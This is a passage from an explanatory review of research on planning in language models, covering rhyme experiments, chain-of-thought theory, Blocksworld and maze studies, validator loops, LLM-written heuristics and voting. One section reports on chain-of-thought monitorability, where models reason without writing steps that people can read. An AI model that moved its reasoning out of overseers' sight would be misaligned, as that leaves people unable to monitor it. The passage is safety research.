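Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when models wrote couplets. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a rhyming rate of about 60% without the change. But the words before the rhyme did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The models mostly wrote the second line without regard to the rhyme, then drew on the first line as the end approached. The larger models seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", in only a few cases.

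This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' finding of backward planning in every model, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could find a rhyme there whatever the wording of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line was the only clue, which makes their test more sensitive to weak effects. The two results are compatible if small models adjust a few words near the end of a line and rarely arrange a whole line around its rhyme. Both studies find stronger effects in larger models.

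### A map and a route in a grid world

Unlike a rhyme, which is a single word, a plan in the Blocksworld sense is a sequence of actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such sequences inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The model had to reach a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. It saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one move at a time.

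The model made optimal moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It also handled a subgoal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states from before and after the written reasoning. The probes recovered several of the moves that followed and a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The states held more information about the layout and later moves before the reasoning, and more about the next move after it. According to their lay summary, many apparently bad moves made sense on the recovered map. In those cases the model may have misread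 the grid rather than chosen a bad route.

The evidence that the model stores a map is more convincing than the evidence that it stores a route. The model only has to output its next move, so a stored sequence of moves would suggest that it looks further ahead. But the probes that recovered the map were non-linear, and such probes can do some of the computation themselves. If the hidden state contains the positions of the agent and its goal, a probe could learn that an agent below and to the left of its goal will soon go up and right, even if the model has chosen no route. Grids in which walls force a long detour would be a better test. Another useful test would be to alter the internal map and see whether the agent's moves change to match.

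### Unwritten reasoning and better pretraining

The largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 can do much more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, it is

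perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a blog post that collects evidence on the question, reports a strong correlation between low perplexity and this ability.

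Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network runs some of its layers repeatedly, which lets more steps build on one another in a single pass.

Both studies are mainly about safety, since people cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. They are also indirect evidence about planning, because a model can solve a harder arithmetic problem without writing out the steps and without considering alternative sequences of actions. Still, the results make it risky to assume that today's strongest models plan internally as little as Qwen3 14B does.

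### What would show internal search

The rhyme serves as a goal, and backward planning means choosing words that lead to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it worked out a line for each and compared them. There was little need for such a comparison, because English offers many ways to write a line ending in either word. In the three-block problem, by contrast, the solver has to discover that picking up B first leads to a tower with A stuck at the bottom. A model that searched internally would represent the result of picking up B, recognise the problem and choose "unstack C" for that reason.

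An experiment could test for this with new problems that offer two legal first actions, only one of which leads to the goal within a fixed number of steps. The wrong action should look better at first, as it does in the three-block problem, and a simple rule such as Gupta and Nau's should not be enough to find the right one. The names should be random strings, and the model would have to give its first action immediately, without writing any reasoning.

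Researchers would then look for the consequences of both actions in the hidden states. The consequences of the rejected action matter more because they never appear in the output, so a probe cannot find them just by predicting what the model will write. They might be in what Anthropic researchers call the J-space, the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, or somewhere less accessible.

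The decisive test would be to change the model's representation of one of these consequences without changing the prompt. If the researchers altered the representation of a dead end so that it indicated an open route, the model should switch to the action that leads there. An equally large change to the representation of an irrelevant fact should not affect its choice. Repeating the test with longer branches would show how many steps ahead the model compares consequences.

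Ma and Rui cite earlier work that found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network, so a neural network can learn to do something like this. Looking ahead is directly useful on almost every move in chess, but producing text rarely requires it, and a language model that has to look ahead can often do so in the text it writes.

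## What step-by-step written reasoning adds

A model can look further ahead by writing out its reasoning than it can in a single forward pass, because each token it writes starts another pass that can build on the last. In a network with 60 layers, one pass allows 60 sequential steps of computation, while a chain of 100 tokens allows up to 6,000. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

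The text also serves as memory, but each token stores little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. In the three-block problem, the model can record "holding C" in a few tokens. If it doesn't, later passes have to work out which block is being held again from the list of actions.

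### What the theorems prove

Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates, each of which computes "and", "or", "not" or the majority of its inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that if a transformer stores its numbers with realistic precision and answers immediately, it can solve only problems in this class.

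Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that are easy to solve one step at a time. One is finding the order of five cups after a long series of rearrangements. A person can solve it by remembering the current order, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers would fail once the series is long enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve this problem if it writes intermediate results, such as the order after each rearrangement.

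Feng and colleagues prove similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, both modulo a prime number. If the same belief about TC⁰ is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer directly at every problem size unless it becomes impractically wide. But a five-layer transformer can evaluate an expression of any length by writing out one simplification at a time. In their experiments, transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while transformers trained on written solutions learned the tasks.

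How much written reasoning adds to what a transformer can compute depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it by writing about t tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
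|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Once a planner has a complete map of the states, planning is like finding a route through one-way streets. But a PDDL file doesn't contain that map, which is often far too large to write out. Since finding a valid plan is PSPACE-complete in general, a chain of thought of polynomial length is probably not enough for every planning problem. It is enough for Blocksworld, where Gupta and Nau's rule finds a plan quickly. Tracking the blocks may not need a chain of thought, because a block's position depends only on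 the last action that moved it, and attention can look that action up.

All of these theorems are about what a transformer could compute with perfectly chosen parameters, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the theory to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

### One false line in a chain

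The table shows two chains a model might write for the three blocks, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Correct chain | Chain with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A. Possible, since C is on A and clear and the hand is empty. Now holding C; A is clear. | Unstack C from A. Possible, since C is on A and clear and the hand is empty. Now C is on the table; A is clear; the hand is empty. |
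| 2 | Put down C. Possible, since the hand holds C. Now C is on the table; the hand is empty. | Pick up B. Possible, since B is on the table and clear and the hand is empty. Now holding B. |
| 3 | Pick up B. Possible, since B is on the table and clear and the hand is empty. Now holding B. | Stack B on C. Possible, since the hand holds B and C is clear. Now B is on C; the hand is empty. |
| 4 | Stack B on C. Possible, since the hand holds B and C is clear. Now B is on C; the hand is empty. | Pick up A. Possible, since A is on the table and clear and the hand is empty. Now holding A. |
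| 5 | Pick up A. Possible, since A is on the table and clear and the hand is empty. Now holding A. | Stack A on B. Possible, since the hand holds A and B is clear. Now A is on B and B is on C. Goal reached. |
| 6 | Stack A on B. Possible, since the hand holds A and B is clear. Now A is on B and B is on C. Goal reached. | |

The second chain goes wrong at the end of step 1, where it treats unstacking as if it put the block on the table. Every later check is correct for the state the model has written down, but a validator would reject the plan at "pick up B" because the hand is still holding C. The last line contains both goal facts, so comparing it with the goal would not expose the mistake. The model would have to go back to the definition of "unstack", and it could then add the missing action to its final answer.

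An error in the chain can also be harmless. If the model wrote after step 1 that A was not clear but picked up A at step 5, the plan would be valid even though the chain contradicted itself.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Before reasoning models existed, people usually got a chain of thought by asking for one or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether models learn a general method from such examples. They used 261 very easy Blocksworld problems, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. A solver only has to read the goal from the bottom up and stack the blocks in that order. The worked examples used fewer blocks.

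| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that check each action and write the new state | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that clear every block to the table and rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

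The third kind of prompt, which demonstrates the format of the correct chain above, hardly helped, though that format works for any PDDL problem. Examples that gave a method for Blocksworld helped much more. With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of learning a procedure, which fits the drop in accuracy as stacks get taller. They also conclude that only the narrowest prompts work. This is too strong, because the clear-and-rebuild method applies to every Blocksworld problem, and Claude did better with it than with the narrower examples.

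Stechly and colleagues also tried to rule out accumulating errors as the cause. Five models correctly answered all 118 single-digit sums with single-digit results. Chains of thought still failed on long expressions built from the same operations, so the researchers attribute the failures to the models' poor grasp of the procedure. But a model that gets every separate sum right may make mistakes in the middle of a long text, as Sinha and colleagues later found with running totals. The coin-flip results were also better than the general conclusion suggests. Given examples of how to track whether a coin is heads up, GPT-4-Turbo stayed above 90% accuracy until the problems reached 31 steps.

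*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that step-by-step examples encourage a single line of thought, which works poorly on problems that require trying several approaches. A worked example usually shows the finished solution and leaves out the failed attempts that came before it.

### Rewarding correct answers

A prompt does not change the network's parameters, so the model has to infer the method from a few examples each time. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters to make the model's successful chains of reasoning more likely. No person has to write these chains, so the model can develop habits that were not in any worked example.

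A common version, called GRPO, compares a group of attempts at one problem. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in training is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The weight applies to every token in the attempt, so if a chain contains a false step but still ends in a valid plan, training reinforces the false step too.

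Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this way of sharing out the reward also favours longer chains. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1's chains during training as a sign that the model was learning to think, but the growth is weak evidence of that if the reward encourages length.

OpenAI has published little about how it built o1-preview and GPT-5, so it is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to their large gains on planning tests. Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess at o1's training.

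Huang and colleagues compared several training methods in 2024, and the most effective raised the share of valid plans on longer problems by only 7%. It used a reward that gave partial credit to invalid plans, based on the longest run of consecutive actions that a plan shared with a reference plan. If the reference was A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model wrote A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the longest shared run was E, F, G, and the reward was 3/7. This kind of reward penalises an invalid plan for differing from the reference, even if the plan is closer to another valid solution.

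### Training a model to check each action

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on the format that had failed as a prompt. In the first phase, the models learned from correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action was or wasn't possible. In the second, the models wrote their own plans as a series of states and actions, and the validator VAL checked every step. It gave either a simple verdict or the specific precondition or effect the model had got wrong. Training then improved the individual steps first and the complete plans afterwards, for up to 15 rounds.

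The models received no feedback during the final test. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 problems per domain.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both phases, simple verdicts | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed verdicts | 94% | 64% | 79% |

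Most of the improvement in Blocksworld came from the explained examples, while Logistics improved mainly in the second phase. With only 100 problems, the five-point advantage of detailed verdicts in Blocksworld could be due to chance, but the 15-point advantage in Mystery Blocksworld is less likely to be. Verma and colleagues report similar gains for GPT-4, which they had limited access to.

An 8-billion-parameter model can learn to write valid plans for small problems, including many with misleading names. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to new domains, because Verma and colleagues do not compare domains in the training data with domains outside it. They also measure whether the final plan is valid, but not whether the checks the model writes during the test are correct. The model may have learned to check preconditions, or to plan better while writing text that resembles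 checking.

### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish between those two possibilities. Large reasoning models write long chains in ordinary language that nobody can check line by line, so the researchers trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the resulting path.

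The records came from A*, a standard heuristic search algorithm. Each line adds a square to the list of squares to explore or marks one as explored. *Beyond A* (2024) had already trained transformers on such records for mazes and Sokoban. Valmeekam and colleagues added a program that checks whether every line a model writes is a legal step of the algorithm.

They then shuffled the records, pairing each maze and its correct path with the record of a search through a different maze. If the records help because models learn to search from them, shuffling should remove the benefit. The table shows how often models found a valid path in new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

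| Records in training | Mazes without loops | Grids with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Correct, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| From other mazes, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 98.5% |

A model trained on mazes without loops and their paths, but no records, scored 10%. Models trained on the wrong records did at least as well as those trained on the right ones, although none of the records they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. On the grids with random walls, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model trained on the right records from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

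The shuffled models' text cannot be the search it appears to be. It also cannot help in the way the theorems describe, because a record of another maze does not carry intermediate results about this one back to the first layer. The extra tokens may still help by giving the network more places to compute in parallel. Learning to predict the records may also have taught the network about grids and distances, since it saw far more text than the model trained only on paths. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning. In a smaller training set, mixtures of correct and shuffled records did worse than either kind alone.

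The results for correctly trained models weaken the idea that the text matters less. In mazes without loops, 97.7% of their correct paths came with a fully valid record, even though a single malformed line invalidated a record. The connection weakened on unfamiliar problems. In a separate experiment, that share fell from 88% on searches of familiar length to 52% on the longest. A model trained on mazes also solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and it often filled its entire context with a search that should have been trivial.

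### Do small maze models represent large reasoning models?

These models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained only on mazes, so they could not have learned that statements about a problem are usually relevant to its solution. A large language model is trained on many texts in which they are, and reinforcement learning then favors chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. It might therefore use its written reasoning in a way that a small maze model does not.

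Valmeekam and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the search records written in English. The columns give the share of the model's paths that were valid on mazes from five generators.

| Fine-tuned on | Wilson (as in training) | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
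| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct records and paths | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Records from other mazes and paths | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Training with the wrong records greatly improved on the original Qwen model, but so did training on paths alone. Adding the wrong records to the paths brought no substantial further improvement, and the correct records gave better results than the wrong ones on every kind of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with those of the small models, citing the wrong records' improvement over the original model, but training on paths alone is the better comparison.

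The depth-first mazes are the most informative. On the Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B could find nearly every path without writing a search, so a chain could add little. On the depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, the model trained on paths alone failed more than a fifth of the time. Correct records almost eliminated those failures, but incorrect ones did not help. These results fit the idea that the content of a chain matters mainly when the network cannot solve the problem directly. But they come from one model on one task, and on the drunkard's-walk mazes even correct records made the results worse.

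Other evidence from pretrained models favours the sceptics. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study that trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using examples with intermediate steps. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers performed better than those trained on correct steps. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that the first version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning, and that its performance fell when the company retrained it to write more readably.

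Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate text helps models and that people can sometimes read it as reasoning. They object to relying on it as an explanation, because its resemblance to human reasoning may be accidental. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's intermediate text or a summary of it were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong. For a planning problem, checking the plan with a validator is a safer basis for trust and doesn't require anyone to read the intermediate text.

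## Adding search and checking from outside the model

Software around the model can call a validator after every attempt and send the errors back to the model, keep a list of alternatives for the model to return to, or hand the whole search to a classical planner. Designers have divided the work between model and software in very different ways, and the division affects how far anyone can trust the plan and how much of it the model produced.

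### A tree of partial solutions

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In 2023 GPT-4 was bad at this. About 60% of its chains of thought had failed by the end of the first equation, and the format didn't let the model go back. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a program to explore several first equations side by side.

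The program prompts GPT-4 to list possible first equations, such as "13 − 9 = 4", which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts GPT-4 three times to judge whether each set of remaining numbers is sure to reach 24, might reach it or cannot. It keeps the five best-rated candidates and repeats the process for the second and third equations. GPT-4 proposes and rates the steps, while ordinary code keeps the records and selects which candidates to explore next. The ratings serve as a planner's heuristic, but GPT-4 produces them by reasoning in words.

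| Method, on 100 hard games | Solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | about half a cent |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% | $0.47 |
| Any correct answer among 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree that keeps one candidate per step | 45% | not reported |
| Tree that keeps five candidates per step | 74% | $0.74 |

At 2023 prices, the full tree cost about 150 times as much as a single chain. The extra text does not explain all of the gain, because 100 separate chains contained slightly more text than the tree but solved fewer games, even when a perfect checker picked out any correct answer.

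The search depends on accurate ratings. In a second experiment, with five-by-five crosswords, the program abandoned any branch that GPT-4 rated impossible. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but rare words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it took for a misspelling. The program solved 4 of 20 puzzles. When Yao and colleagues turned this pruning off, the program did worse overall, but it came across the solutions to three puzzles that the pruned search had missed.

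The method did not carry over well to longer plans. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to Blocksworld, where it solved 1 of 20 tasks. GPT-4 ranked partial plans sensibly but often failed to determine whether a plan reached the goal, and most attempts ran out of time because every branch required more calls to the model.

### Proposals from the model, checks from a validator

Validators are good at checking whether a plan reaches its goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a design called *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model proposes complete plans and outside programs called critics test them.

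Suppose the model answers the three-block problem with "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B". The validator VAL reports that the third action is impossible because A is not clear. A controller puts this message into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan. The loop continues until every critic of correctness accepts the plan or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. Other critics can judge style or preference, and Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to do this because these judgments don't need a guarantee of correctness.

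This loop outputs a plan only if the plan is valid according to the critics' description of the problem. Whether it outputs any plan depends on the model, which has to write a valid one for the critics to accept. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are misleading. For comparison, the best single-attempt score that Kambhampati and colleagues list for ordinary Blocksworld is 59.3%, by Claude 3 Opus.

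If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, roughly GPT-4's rate, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of problems. The actual figure was 82%, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain problems, where the model kept proposing bad plans despite the validator's feedback.

The same loop can handle requests not written in PDDL. In a test of travel planning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had met all of a traveller's constraints in only 0.7% of cases. Adding critics for the budget and similar constraints raised performance to about six times the baseline within ten rounds, but most requests were still unmet. The models also wrote working code for several of these critics and, with light supervision, helped list the critics the task needed.

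### Translation for a classical planner

Liu and colleagues moved the search entirely out of the model. In their system, LLM+P, GPT-4 reads a description in English and writes a PDDL task file. A classical planner then finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English. A person has to write the domain file and provide one example of a correct translation.

LLM+P produced valid plans for 97 of 140 tasks from seven domains, while GPT-4 alone produced them for 24. In Blocksworld, LLM+P solved 90% of tasks, all with shortest plans. It solved none in Floortile, because GPT-4's task files left tiles disconnected and the robots could not cross the floor. Without the example translation, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. GPT-4 once used a fact called "empty" that the domain file did not contain, and left out the fact that one of the blocks was on the table.

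Some translation errors are worse than others because they are harder to notice, as the three blocks show. If the task file omits "B on table", the hand can never pick up B, and the planner reports that no plan exists, which somebody will notice. If the file instead omits the goal "B on C", the planner returns a four-action plan that puts A on B and stops. The plan is valid for the file, so a validator that reads the same file will accept it. Monti and colleagues saw this second kind of error when GPT-5-mini described the wrong Sokoban corridor to a planner.

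The domain file also requires human work, which is easy to overlook. *Large Language Models for Planning*, a 2025 survey, describes a later system in which the model also drafts the domain file, then corrects it using feedback from validation tools and human experts. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the robot using their system could detect when a request called for a planner. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* found that, in choosing between a model and a planner, knowing which problems that particular model gets wrong matters more than how difficulty is measured.

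### Heuristics written by a model

A planner with the right files can still search for too long if its heuristic works poorly in the domain. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write better heuristics.

For each domain, the researchers sent the same prompt to a model 25 times. The prompt contained the domain file, a small and a large training task, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. Each reply was a heuristic written as a Python function. The researchers ran all 25 functions on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that function on every new task in the domain without calling the model again.

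The planner ran greedy best-first search, which always looks next at the state with the lowest heuristic estimate. The planner itself generates the legal actions and tests for the goal, so a bad heuristic can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

DeepSeek R1 wrote a short function for Blocksworld that adds 1 for each block out of place, plus 2 for each block on top of it. In the three-block problem, this gives 2 after "unstack C from A" and 4 after "pick up B", so the search correctly tries unstacking C first. The standard heuristic from the planner FF, which ignores that actions delete facts, ranks "pick up B" higher. In Spanner, R1's function assigns a different unused spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners, a shortage that FF's heuristic does not account for.

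With R1's functions, the planner Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 with FF's heuristic. The test tasks were much larger than the training ones, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. Pyperplan is a slow teaching program written in Python. Corrêa and colleagues also tried traditional heuristics in Fast Downward, a fast planner written in C++, and the best of them solved 324 tasks. A method that learns heuristics statistically from solved tasks solved 371.

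In later tests, Corrêa and colleagues also had R1 write whole plans without tools. The tasks were new but came from the same eight domains and size ranges, so the results can be roughly compared.

| Domain | Planner with FF's heuristic | Planner with R1's heuristic | R1 writing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27% | 73% | 42% |
| Childsnack | 19% | 24% | 73% |
| Floortile | 11% | 4% | 11% |
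| Miconic | 82% | 100% | 60% |
| Rovers | 31% | 36% | 20% |
| Sokoban | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Spanner | 33% | 78% | 84% |
| Transport | 32% | 66% | 36% |
| All eight | 34% | 52% | 44% |

In five of the eight domains, the planner solved more tasks using R1's heuristics than R1 solved by writing plans itself. In Childsnack, by contrast, R1 solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks itself, while the planner solved only a quarter using R1's heuristic. All three methods struggled in Sokoban and Floortile, where R1's heuristics did no better than FF's.

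The approach is also cheap. Generating the 25 functions for one domain with R1 cost about 77 cents, roughly what it cost to solve one Game of 24 puzzle with Tree of Thoughts two years earlier, and the functions can be reused for any number of tasks in that domain. However, 8.5% of R1's functions crashed on all the training tasks, as did 64.5% of those from a much smaller model trained to imitate R1. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied the idea to problems with numeric quantities, including some that are awkward to write in PDDL, and matched leading numeric planners in many cases.

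### When a model criticises its own plans

If a model could check its own plans, people wouldn't have to do the work of writing a validator or a domain file. Checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this matters only if the model actually carries out a checking procedure. If it retrieves a plausible-sounding verdict instead, the verdict may be no better than the plan.

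The early experiments supported them. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) compared two planning loops, one in which a language model checked the plans and one in which a sound validator did. The model-checked loop produced fewer good plans, which the paper attributes to the model's poor checking. Kambhampati's group also had GPT-4 colour graphs so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at judging colourings than at producing them, and repeated self-criticism gave worse results than taking its first answer.

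That a second look can do harm is surprising, but simple arithmetic explains it. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the model accepts a correct plan, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If it keeps making fresh attempts until it accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted plan is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If a model that is right 40% of the time accepts 90% of correct plans and 30% of wrong ones, the loop raises its accuracy to 67%. If it accepts 60% of correct plans and 70% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 36%, because the loop discards correct plans more often than wrong ones. Accuracy drops below its starting level whenever the model accepts a smaller share of correct plans than of wrong ones. This happened with graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected correct colourings it had found by luck and finished with a wrong one. In a real loop, false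 criticism can also make the next attempt worse, so accuracy may fall even when the model accepts a slightly larger share of correct plans than of wrong ones. A sound validator accepts every correct plan and no wrong ones, so it can only help.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) separated self-criticism into judging the answer, writing the criticism and using it. Models did poorly at all three, and the errors compounded. The study also found that models could get good results without criticism if they guessed many times and a sound verifier picked out a correct guess. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback in an LLM-Modulo loop may therefore come from the extra attempts, so a fair test of feedback has to compare it with the same number of independent guesses.

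These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and models can get better at checking. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports better plans from self-criticism alone. Its prompt has the model check each action's preconditions against the current state, which is close to what a validator does. This result also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.5-27B was good at identifying the first impossible step in a faulty plan. The early failures therefore seem to reflect how badly those models checked, and do not show that self-criticism must fail. A validator still has an advantage, because any mistakes it makes are unrelated to the model's.

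### A million steps without an error

Where no validator exists, a system can compare several answers from the same model. Voting is a strong remedy for random slips, which otherwise compound over a long plan. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. If three copies answer and the majority wins, the step comes out right when all three are right or exactly two are:

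0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997.

The chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row then rises from about 0.004% to 74%, but the chance of a million correct steps in a row is still practically zero.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) set out to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered a single move. The prompt gave the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returned the move and the resulting positions, which went into the next call.

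For every move, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any run that the right answer wins by three then gives a run that the wrong answer wins by three. The first run is always more likely by the same factor, (p / (1 − p))³, where p is the accuracy of one vote, so this factor is also the odds that the right answer wins. At 99% accuracy, the odds are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1.

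| Accuracy of one vote | How the system decides | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One answer | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99% | Two of three | 74% | practically 0 |
| 99% | Lead of three | 99.9% | 34% |
| 99.9% | One answer | 37% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | Two of three | 99.7% | 4% |
| 99.9% | Lead of three | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand short replies, so the bottom row is the closest to the actual experiment. The system completed all the moves without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, so voting roughly tripled the cost. Meyerson and colleagues chose this small model because it had the lowest projected total cost of the commercial models they compared, although o3-mini made fewer mistakes.

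Voting works best on very small steps. Two copies of a model that each write 1,000 moves will rarely produce identical lists unless both lists are flawless. At 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes more than 20,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The weak point of voting is the assumption that errors are independent. One move took 18 votes because something about the arrangement of disks led several copies of the model to make the same mistake. They read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one when it was disk 2, and chose to put disk 13 there. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of success to 23%. The system reduced the risk of shared errors by discarding replies that were too long or wrongly formatted,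 since these often came from confused reasoning. A validator would have rejected the move at once, because putting disk 13 on disk 2 is illegal.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical analysis, treats the experiment as an example of how small steps with cross-checks can push errors close to zero. It excludes general debates between models from its basic theory because debate messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

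The experiment demonstrates reliable execution, but the model never had to look ahead, because people supplied the rule that determines every move and divided the task into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues state this clearly, and they also ran a smaller test in which copies of GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones. However, textbooks already explain how to break up a multiplication, while no such method is known for most new planning problems.

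### Who gets credit for the plan

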